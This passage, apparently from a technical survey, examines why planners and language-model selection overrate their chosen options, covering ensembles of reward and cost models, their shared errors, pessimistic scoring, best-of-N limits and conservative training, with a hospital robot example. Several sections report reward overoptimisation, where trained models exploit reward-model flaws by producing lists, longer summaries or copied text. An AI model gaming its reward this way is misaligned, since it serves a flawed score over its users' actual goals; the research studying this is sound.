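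Search makes this problem worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, a single model underestimated the chosen plan's cost by 6.5 on average. The mean of four such models with a correlation of 0.5 would underestimate it by about 5.1, of which 4.1 is shared error. Averaging removes much of the individual error, so the planner now selects mainly for shared error. The models also don't disagree more about the chosen plan than about any other. With Gaussian errors, the differences between the models are independent of both their mean and the shared error, so a plan can have the lowest mean predicted cost without an unusual spread. Under these assumptions, disagreement can't be used to detect the optimizer's curse. It can help only if it varies from plan to plan and tends to be large where the errors are large, as in the kitchen example.

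Models trained on comparisons can also disagree just because their zero points differ, a difference that doesn't affect which plan is chosen. Afrin and Shihab's full formula for disagreement includes a term for these offsets. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses them during training with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

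### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic calculated from the models' scores, including the standard deviation, can detect the error that all the models share. Let c be the true cost of each plan, e(j) the error of model j, and h any function of the plan that averages zero over the candidates. Suppose the true cost were instead c + h and each model's error were e(j) − h. Each score is the sum of the true cost and the model's error, so every score would stay the same, as would any statistic calculated from the scores, even though the shared error would differ by h. For example, the four scores for the wet floor would still be 6, 6, 7 and 5 if wet floors were harmless.

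The designers therefore need either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a labelled test trip, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise. The outside evidence can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that if the ensemble is judged against another learned model whose errors are independent noise, the variance of that noise is added in full to the estimated shared error, while the measured disagreement stays the same. If the outside model makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the estimate of shared error will be too low. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside judges, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

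### Ensembles of reward models

Most experiments on how much error real ensembles share come from work on language models. They use reward models, where the search selects for high scores, so the dangerous errors are overestimates.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement predicts error. Their reward models compared summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. All started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and resampled training data. To have a known right answer, Gleave and Irving first trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36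 with 42, which by their calculation explains 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

Disagreement also didn't help Gleave and Irving choose which data to collect. A model trained on human labels for the comparisons that the ensemble disagreed about most was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network, and speculated that ensembles of thousands might give adequate uncertainty estimates. A larger ensemble does measure the spread more precisely, but Afrin and Shihab's result implies that the error its members share would not show up in the spread at any size.

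In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues got much more encouraging results. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which uses a large reward model as the standard of quality. Coste and colleagues trained five small models on the same set of the large model's labels, changing only the random seed, which set the final layer's initial weights and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

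In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The large model scored the ensembles' final picks about 30% higher than those of the average single reward model with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality under the plain mean eventually fell as the number of answers grew, but it did not fall under the other two rules. In the second test, Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the ensemble. On their own, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. They prevented it when the researchers added a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

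The noise in this experiment was probably easier for an ensemble to handle than the mistakes of real raters, who can all favour the same feature of an answer in a way that randomly flipped labels don't. Gleave and Irving recall an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences. The researchers on that project blamed raters who were short of time and preferred copies because they were easy to check for accuracy. Every member of an ensemble trained on such labels would learn to score copying highly.

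Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, and they tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time in the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

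They then built ensembles of five reward models. In the summarisation task, with the largest reward models, an ensemble with five different pretraining seeds picked summaries that beat the original language model's 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for the average single model. These comparisons were scored by a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. An independent language model also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models, but during reinforcement learning its ratings revealed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model's had.

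Reward models with different pretraining still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, lists rose to roughly half of its answers, both with the ensemble as the reward and with each of three of its five members alone. Only about 8% of the human-preferred answers in the training data were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Ensembles hardly helped in the accuracy task, perhaps because all the models rewarded saying very little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. A planner's search can likewise reach plans far from its cost model's training data.

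Single models can also compete with ensembles. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a reward model with eight interchangeable copies of some of its layers, then merged the copies into one ordinary network by a weighted average. During reinforcement learning, the merged network generally achieved higher quality than ensembles of four models with different seeds, and scoring an answer took one model instead of four. Some overoptimisation remained. The networks were small, and the larger reward model that judged quality had learned from the same preference data, so any bias in those data could have gone unnoticed.

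### Errors shared by models from different developers

Language models from different companies can still share errors, though combining them might help more than changing the pretraining seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but after allowing for these factors, the paper still found that more accurate models had more errors in common. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of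 the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent models a panel of nine language models from seven families was equivalent to. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent models. By the same formula, adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on a second set of sentences it beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

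All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 29 of those. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel of independent judges. People often disagree about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset.

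### Afrin and Shihab's audit

Kim and Kohli studied fixed sets of questions, while Afrin and Shihab measured what happens when an ensemble chooses among answers that a language model has generated. In their first audit, reward models picked the best of 32 answers from each of two small language models, and a separate reward model outside the ensembles was used to measure quality. An ensemble of four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. Compared with a single model, it overstated the chosen answer's quality by 33% less for one language model and 46% less for the other, but the shortfall in quality from the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. Because the measure of quality was itself a learned model, its noise may have made the ensemble's errors look more correlated than they were.

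The second audit used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible combinations of five reward models. At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the mean score of all five models found a correct answer for 12 of those 44, and selecting by the best single model found one for nine. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the models by their error correlations each found 13. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

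Ensembling itself helped a little. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all the combinations. It reduced overstatement much more clearly. An ensemble can thus make a planner's predictions less overstated without making its choices much better.

This is weak evidence for preferring the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and solved just 3% of the items, so the reward models had few correct answers to select. With so few successes and only 120 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a modestly better rule. Coste and colleagues, who searched much harder and added label noise, found that the mean failed where more cautious rules worked. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually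 the best or close to it.

### Whether larger networks disagree less

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives some evidence that the members of an ensemble disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied the width of their layers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the wider networks disagreed less, including on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which were not in the training data.

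Kirsch suggests this happens because a wide network already behaves like an average over many smaller ones. If so, wide networks in an ensemble would disagree less, since averages vary less than the things they average. Kirsch confirmed the effect for explicit averages by training 24 image classifiers, dividing them into groups and averaging the predictions within each group. As the groups grew larger, the averages became more alike, and disagreement between them became a worse signal of unfamiliar images. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates inside a single wide network.

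An ensemble can disagree less on unfamiliar inputs and still detect them just as well. In Kirsch's digit experiment, the wider networks disagreed less on clothing but were slightly better at telling it from digits, because disagreement on the digits had fallen too. A planner that ranks plans by disagreement might therefore work as well with a larger network. But a planner that uses a fixed threshold or a fixed multiple of the standard deviation would become less cautious if its engineers moved to a larger network and kept the old setting.

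In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a related result for simplified networks that have more parameters than training examples and learn only their last layer. An infinite ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance within the ensemble equals the expected squared difference between a finite network's prediction and that of the infinitely wide one. It therefore measures how much the prediction would change with a bigger network. This can match how much the prediction would change with more data, but in general it need not.

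Training for longer can also remove disagreement. Young trained eight small networks on many randomly drawn versions of the two-region problem. During training, a standard measure of their disagreement fell from 0.23 to 0.00035, while the correct value remained 0.37, because all eight had learned the same sensible hedge between the possible answers. This result applies best to systems trained across many related tasks. For a cost model trained once on a single dataset, the formula with the initial weights is a better guide.

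### From language models to planners

Picking the best of n answers is random shooting with answers in place of plans, so the same arithmetic of shared and individual errors applies to both. The causes of shared error are probably similar too. A robot's cost models may all use the same pretrained vision network and learn from the same labels, provided by staff with the same habits. If so, an ensemble that varies only the seed would resemble those of Gleave and Irving more than an ensemble of independent experts.

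The measured effective sizes of 1.5 and 2.2 apply less well to learned cost models, because they come from particular language models answering particular questions. Small cost models trained from scratch on robot data may differ from one another more than copies of a fine-tuned language model do. Gleave and Irving note that in an earlier project with simulated robots and Atari games, using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label helped in about three quarters of the tasks. The correlation between the models' errors also depends on which plans are used to measure it. A planner that follows gradients may reach plans where the errors are more or less correlated than on any set of test cases.

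Planners also have a source of shared error that a panel of language-model judges lacks. The judges all read the actual answer, but the robot's cost models score a predicted future, and if it comes from a single world model, they all receive the same mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts a dry floor, even a perfect ensemble of cost models would agree on a low cost. The designers can train several world models too, as Evers and colleagues did with their four dynamics heads, but those can also share errors.

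On the other hand, engineers can often check a robot's plan more directly than people can judge an essay's quality. They can run the plan in a simulator, and sensors can record a collision or a skid. The hospital's engineers could wet part of the floor in an empty corridor and send the robot across with a tray of water. But they would have to think of testing wet floors themselves, because the scores don't indicate a problem there.

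## Pessimistic scoring of plans

A pessimistic planner ranks plans by the highest cost they could plausibly have. For each plan p, it computes an estimated cost ĉ(p) and an uncertainty margin Γ(p), which should be large enough that the true cost c(p) does not exceed ĉ(p) + Γ(p). It then picks the plan with the lowest upper bound. With a reward model, the planner instead subtracts the margin from the estimated reward and picks the plan with the highest lower bound.

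Systems that learn by trial and error often favor uncertain actions, because trying them brings in new data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a system with only a fixed dataset gains nothing from such optimism. Pessimism keeps that system to actions with plentiful data, but it also makes the system avoid good actions that have little data.

### Penalties and worst cases

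Engineers usually compute the upper bound in one of two ways. The first is to add a penalty λu to the plan's mean predicted cost, where u measures the uncertainty (for example, the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions) and λ sets how cautious the planner is. The 2019 driving experiment trained its policy on a cost of this form. The second is to take the worst case, which for an ensemble is the highest cost that any member predicts for the plan.

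The highest of J scores is never more than √(J − 1) standard deviations above their mean, so with four models the worst case is at most the penalised score with λ = 1.73. The worst case tends to become more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores are Gaussian, the highest is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean for four models, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use the worst case to train language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They split the comparisons into disjoint subsets, train one model on each, and make an answer likely only if every model finds it reasonably likely. In their theory, the best ensemble is the smallest one that still guarantees pessimism. Models trained on comparisons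 have arbitrary zero points, which they correct for by subtracting each model's average score on answers to the same prompt elsewhere in the data. Without a similar correction, a cost model whose zero point was 100 higher than the others' would supply the highest score for every plan, and the ensemble would behave like that one model.

The two forms are also related when the uncertainty is about the world model. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, consider every world model whose predictions stay within a set number of standard deviations of the learned one. They define a policy's pessimistic cost as its expected total cost under the worst of these models. Finding the worst model is intractable, so they simulate the policy only in the learned model and add λ times that model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. They prove that if λ is large enough,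 the resulting total is at least as high as the worst-case cost. λ converts uncertainty about the next state into uncertainty about cost, so it grows with the largest possible cost per step and with how far ahead the system looks. Their formula for λ includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's cost relative to the step before. This factor is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so a λ large enough for the proof to hold can make a planner extremely cautious.

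### Risk aversion and imitation

Pessimism differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of chance outcomes. Suppose a route that uses a lift costs 5 half the time and 15 when the lift is busy. After 10,000 recorded trips, the hospital knows the average cost of 10 to within about 0.05, so a pessimistic planner adds almost no penalty. A risk-averse planner still penalises the route because the next trip could cost either 5 or 15.

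Chance does affect a pessimistic score indirectly, by making the average harder to learn. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a formula in which the margin is roughly proportional to √(variance/n), where n is the number of observations. The lift's margin would therefore be ten times as large after 100 trips as after 10,000. A cruder margin replaces the variance with its largest possible value, which the review calls overly pessimistic. A hospital may well want its robot to be both pessimistic and risk-averse, which would require two separate terms in the score.

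Pessimism also differs from imitating past behaviour. Suppose the robot's records contain 5,000 corridor trips with an average cost of 10 and 400 courtyard trips with an average cost of 6. If the costs of single trips have a standard deviation of 5, the courtyard's average has a standard error of only 0.25, and a pessimistic planner chooses the courtyard. A planner that imitated the robot's usual behaviour would stay in the corridor. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, do not limit how far a pessimistic policy may depart from the one that collected the data, and point out that it can do much better than that policy.

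### The robot's three plans

The table applies both forms to the hospital robot's plans.

| Plan | Mean score | Mean + 1 standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Highest of four scores | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (corridor) | 10 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11 | 10 |
| B (kitchen) | 7 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 14 | 30 |
| C (wet floor) | 6 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7 | 40 |

If the robot can choose only between the corridor and the kitchen, pessimism works. The planner switches to the corridor once the kitchen's score, 7 + 4.42λ, exceeds the corridor's, 10 + 0.71λ, which happens above λ ≈ 0.81. The worst case also favours the corridor, at 11 against 14 for the kitchen. Both bounds are far below the kitchen's true cost of 30, but the planner only needs to rank the kitchen as worse than the corridor.

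When the wet floor is available, the planner chooses it under both forms. Its scores have the same spread as the corridor's, so the penalty raises both by the same amount, and the wet floor's penalized score is 4 lower than the corridor's at every λ.

When the uncertainty estimates are right, a moderate penalty makes the planner much less likely to choose an unfamiliar plan. In the earlier example with 990 familiar plans and ten unfamiliar ones, the planner chose an unfamiliar plan 97% of the time. Adding λ times the true standard deviation of each plan's error to its score reduces this to about 59% with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 2 and 1% with λ = 3.

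### The argument for pessimism

The main theoretical argument compares the chosen plan, s, with any other plan q that the planner could have picked. It has three premises.

1. For every plan p that the planner could choose, c(p) ≤ ĉ(p) + Γ(p).
2. The planner finds the plan with the lowest ĉ(p) + Γ(p).
3. The estimate for q is not too high by more than its margin, so ĉ(q) ≤ c(q) + Γ(q).

Applying the premises in order gives

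c(s) ≤ ĉ(s) + Γ(s) ≤ ĉ(q) + Γ(q) ≤ c(q) + 2Γ(q).

The chosen plan therefore costs at most 2Γ(q) more than q. If the planner instead ignores the margins and picks the plan with the lowest ĉ, then ĉ(s) ≤ ĉ(q), and the same bounds give c(s) ≤ c(q) + Γ(q) + Γ(s). This guarantee is weaker when Γ(s) is large, and search tends to pick plans with large errors. The pessimistic guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about q, so if Γ is small for the best plan, the planner does nearly as well as that plan even when Γ is large for the others.

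The first premise is the hardest to satisfy, because the bounds must hold for all plans at once. If each bound holds 95% of the time, about 50 of 1,000 bounds will fail, and the planner may choose one of those 50 plans because its bound is too low. For K plans with Gaussian errors, margins of √(2 log(K/δ)) standard deviations make all the upper bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 standard deviations for a single plan, 4.5 for 1,000 plans and 4.9 for 10,000. Searching more plans without raising λ therefore weakens the guarantee.

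The second premise can also fail, since a planner rarely finds the exact minimum, but this failure is less serious. If the chosen plan's upper bound is 1 above the lowest available, the guarantee loosens by 1.

The guarantee may be of little use even when all three premises hold. λ would have to be about 48.1 for the wet floor's upper bound to reach its true cost of 40. The premises would then hold for all three of the robot's plans, but the wet floor and the corridor would both have a margin of 34, so the planner would still choose the wet floor. The guarantee would be only that the chosen plan costs no more than 10 + 2 × 34 = 78. With a margin of 1 for the corridor and 34 for the wet floor, the planner would choose correctly, and the guaranteed cost would be at most 12. The designers therefore need a large margin for the wet floor and a small one for the corridor, which no choice of λ can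 provide.

### Decisions in sequence

The proof above treats a whole plan as a single choice. Jin and colleagues extend it to sequences of decisions in a world with randomness, where a system must learn a policy from a fixed dataset. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. Stated in terms of cost, it does the following at each step:

1. It estimates from the data what each action in each state would cost, including the costs expected later.
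2. It adds a margin Γ(s, a) that depends on how well the data cover that state and action.
3. It clips the result to the range of possible costs.
4. It picks the action with the lowest result in each state and passes that result back as the later cost for the previous step.

Each step's score includes the margins from later steps, so a route that starts in a familiar corridor and ends in an unknown basement scores poorly from the first step.

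Jin and colleagues prove that if the margins cover the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps at once, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the optimal policy's by at most twice the sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. When outcomes are random, the bound uses the average of this sum over the paths that the optimal policy could take in the real world. With finitely many states and deterministic transitions, each margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times that step appears in the data. Four times as many records of the best route therefore roughly halve the bound, while records of other routes do not affect it.

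The proof splits a policy's loss into three parts. The first comes from not taking the action with the highest learned value, so it disappears if the algorithm always takes that action. The second is the uncertainty about the optimal path. The third, which the paper calls spurious correlation, arises because the same data determine both the errors and the policy that exploits them. Pessimism removes this third part, which is the optimizer's curse for sequential decisions.

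No method can remove the uncertainty about the optimal path. For any algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a problem in which the expected loss is at least a constant multiple of that uncertainty. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their upper bound matches this limit, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. A planner that uses neural networks has no such formula for its margins, so its designers would have to show separately that the margins cover the errors.

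### Scores learned from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study systems that learn a reward from human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the standard formula for comparisons gives the probability of each human choice. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With more comparisons, the weights become accurate for the feature differences that the comparisons cover, but they can remain wrong for the rest.

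Such partial accuracy can be useless to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which this greedy system loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. Under the same assumption about what the data cover, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of comparisons and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

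More data can fail to help. Suppose raters compare the corridor with another indoor route thousands of times and find them about equally good, but compare the corridor with a route through the car park only once. The car park's true cost is 1.4 higher, so by the comparison formula there is a 20% chance that the rater prefers it. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives the car park the best score and a greedy planner sends the robot there. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, and further comparisons of the two indoor routes don't reduce it. A pessimistic planner would give the car park a wide margin because its score rests on one comparison, and would choose an indoor route.

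### When pessimism is not the best rule

The guarantee of at most twice the uncertainty doesn't prove that pessimism beats other rules. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares pessimism with the alternatives in a simple setting, where a system chooses one of k options using nᵢ past observations of each option i. It scores each option by its average reward plus α/√nᵢ and picks the highest. A negative α makes the system pessimistic and a positive one optimistic, while with α = 0 it uses the averages alone.

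Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules are as good as any algorithm in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, provided that α isn't too far from zero. The worst-case loss depends on the least observed option. If we can't tell from the data whether that option is the best or the worst, any rule may choose wrongly.

The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. If the data contain many observations of a good option, a pessimistic rule picks it, while an optimistic rule may pick a bad, untried one. If the well-observed options are all bad and the untried ones are good, the optimistic rule does better. Simulations with 100 options produced cases of both kinds. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can be close to the best on every problem. Any algorithm that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse than another algorithm on some other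 problem.

They still give two reasons to prefer pessimism. Pessimism needs only one good option to be well observed, whereas optimism needs good data on all the options that are worse than some good one. If m of the k options are chosen at random to be well observed, the guarantee for pessimism is better than the one for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This bound is 50% when one of two options is well observed and 99.6% when five of ten are. The calculation compares the guarantees, and actual losses may differ.

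The other reason is a different standard of optimality, which pessimism meets. Xiao and colleagues measure loss relative to how hard it is to predict the best option's value from the data, instead of considering the largest loss on any problem. A large loss then counts for less when the data contain little information about the best option, since any method would struggle. Their results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, although Xiao and colleagues present them as a challenge to the claim that pessimism is optimal and name Jin and colleagues among those who make it. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues also measures loss relative to the uncertainty about the optimal path.

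The case for pessimism in a hospital depends largely on whether the records include a good plan. They probably do for routine deliveries, since porters and engineers chose the recorded routes for sensible reasons. If a fire closes every recorded route, the records may cover only bad options, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the best-documented one.

### Staying near a base model

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse how best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, can fail even when the reward model is accurate on typical answers. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on answers drawn from the base model, the language model that generates the answers. A coverage number C measures how far the base model is from a better policy. For example, if 5% of the base model's answers are correct and the better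 policy is the base model restricted to those answers, C is 20.

With rewards between 0 and R, the loss of best-of-N relative to the better policy is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second term rises because the search is more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss does grow in proportion to ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

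This is much faster than the √(2 log K) growth for sub-Gaussian errors, because a model with a small mean squared error can still make rare large mistakes. A reward model that overrates one answer in 100 by 0.5 and is otherwise perfect has an ε of only 0.05.

Huang and colleagues limit how far the choice can move from the base model. Their algorithm is designed to sample from the distribution of answers with the highest average reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the distribution differs from the base model's. In this distribution, an answer with score r̂ is max(0, (r̂ − t)/β) times as likely as under the base model, where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N answers to estimate t, then accepts each answer with probability proportional to this factor and returns the first one accepted.

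Because the weights are linear in the score, no answer can become much more than R/β times as likely as it was under the base model. If β is a hundredth of R, an answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly can go from a probability of one in 10,000 to at most about 1%. Best-of-N with a very large N would almost certainly return that answer or a similar one.

Staying close to a base model counts as pessimism here because the reward model is accurate, on average, for the base model's answers, and the divergence limits how large the average error can become under the new distribution. With the right β, the loss is at most a constant times √C·ε. This bound does not change as N grows, so performance can still fall, but not below the level the bound guarantees. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound in general, except in the constant. They also note that the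 more common Kullback–Leibler penalty, which weights answers exponentially, can miss this guarantee whatever its strength.

In experiments, the gains were largest with weak reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The search budget was 8,192 answers, and the pessimistic method used the best value of β.

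| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Many of the differences in the full set of experiments were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal.

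To use the method, a robot's designers would need a base distribution of plans on which the cost model is accurate. They could use a policy trained to imitate recorded trips, though it would rarely propose a good route that is missing from the records. Random sequences of actions would be unsuitable because they may be unlike anything in the cost model's training data.

### Penalising each candidate

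Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise the chi-squared method as too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them incorrectly. Their method gives each answer its own penalty, based on how unfamiliar it is to the reward model. Block also worked on the chi-squared paper.

The method, which they call caution, adapts a technique for making learning systems explore. A curious system trains a predictor network and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a situation is new and worth visiting. Yu and colleagues treat the same error as a reason for distrust:

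1. They freeze the reward model and read off its internal features for an answer, taken from the output of an early group of layers.
2. They train a second network to predict these features on answers that the language model gives to a set of training questions. This requires no human labels.
3. When choosing among N new answers, they compute the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. Familiar answers should give small errors and unusual ones large errors.
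4. They put the reward and the prediction error on a common scale, subtract the weighted error from the reward, and pick the answer with the highest result.

They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with OASST as the reward model. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method picks from 512 candidates. The last column shows the best result for the reward model alone at any number of candidates.

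| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both | Reward model alone, best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 | 17.3 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage from a large search budget. The weight on the penalty mattered, but it didn't need fine tuning. In a separate run with 512 candidates, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no weight on the penalty to 76.0% with a weight of 0.4, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 79.8%. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, as the original exploration technique does, worked much less well and never got above 74.9%. The reward model's own features are evidently more useful for detecting which answers it might misjudge.

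More accurate predictors did not always lead to higher final accuracy. The predictors with the lowest training error, 0.127, led to final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, while simpler ones with errors of 0.24 to 0.28 reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer helps identify them.

The method also provably beats best-of-N in a simplified model where the true reward depends linearly on a few familiar directions of the feature space and the learned reward is wrong only outside them. The prediction error approximates how far an answer extends outside these directions. With a large enough penalty, the expected gap between the chosen answer and the best available one stays bounded as N grows, while the gap for best-of-N keeps growing. If the misleading part of the score varies as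 much as the true part, best-of-N achieves only about 71% of the possible gain, however large N is.

The robot's problem with the wet floor cannot arise under the model's assumptions. If a wet floor has the same features as a polished one, neither prediction error nor ensemble disagreement will detect it. But if the features differ when the floor is wet, the error of a predictor trained only on dry corridors could flag the wet floor even when the predictions of all four cost models agree.

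### When the penalty works better alone

The results on BigBench-Hard are better evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. As the number of candidates grew to 512, accuracy under the reward model alone fell from its peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model evidently gave its highest scores almost entirely to wrong answers, so adding it to the penalty halved the accuracy that the penalty reached alone.

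Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. They argue that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model relies on surface signs of quality, such as long step-by-step explanations. The penalty instead favours answers that resemble familiar ones. In one of their examples, the reward model ranks a wordy, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moves it to 996th.

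Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K examples, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer after a special marker, which the wordy solution does not follow. They note that many answers to the easier problems contain the right result in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. The gain in accuracy may therefore overstate how well the penalty selects for sound reasoning.

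Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the estimated reward, so it is not pessimism as defined at the start of this section. It is equivalent to making λ very large, and a robot that followed it would always take the most familiar route, whatever the cost model's score. This rule did best on two of the three test sets, which means that the margins in the combined score were too small to cover the reward model's errors there. On GSM8K, where the reward model was more useful, the combination did slightly better than the penalty alone.

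The best λ therefore depends on how reliable the score is, and Yu and colleagues expect it to vary with the task and the reward model. They could tell which weighting worked because they had the correct answers. The hospital's engineers might choose λ on corridor trips, where the cost model ranks plans well, then send the robot into a new wing, where that λ is far too small.

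## Training the cost model itself to be conservative

Engineers can also train the cost model to predict high costs for unfamiliar plans. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost and needs no ensemble or margin at run time. But the engineers have to decide during training which predictions to raise and by how much, before they know which plans the search will find.

### Conservative Q-learning

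A Q-function estimates the total cost of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Systems that learn one from a fixed dataset usually train it partly on its own estimates. For a recorded step that cost c and led to state s′, the target is y = c + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. If the dataset has no example of a′ in s′, it can't correct an error in Q(s′, a′). When that estimate is too low, the target is also too low, and the error spreads to earlier states.

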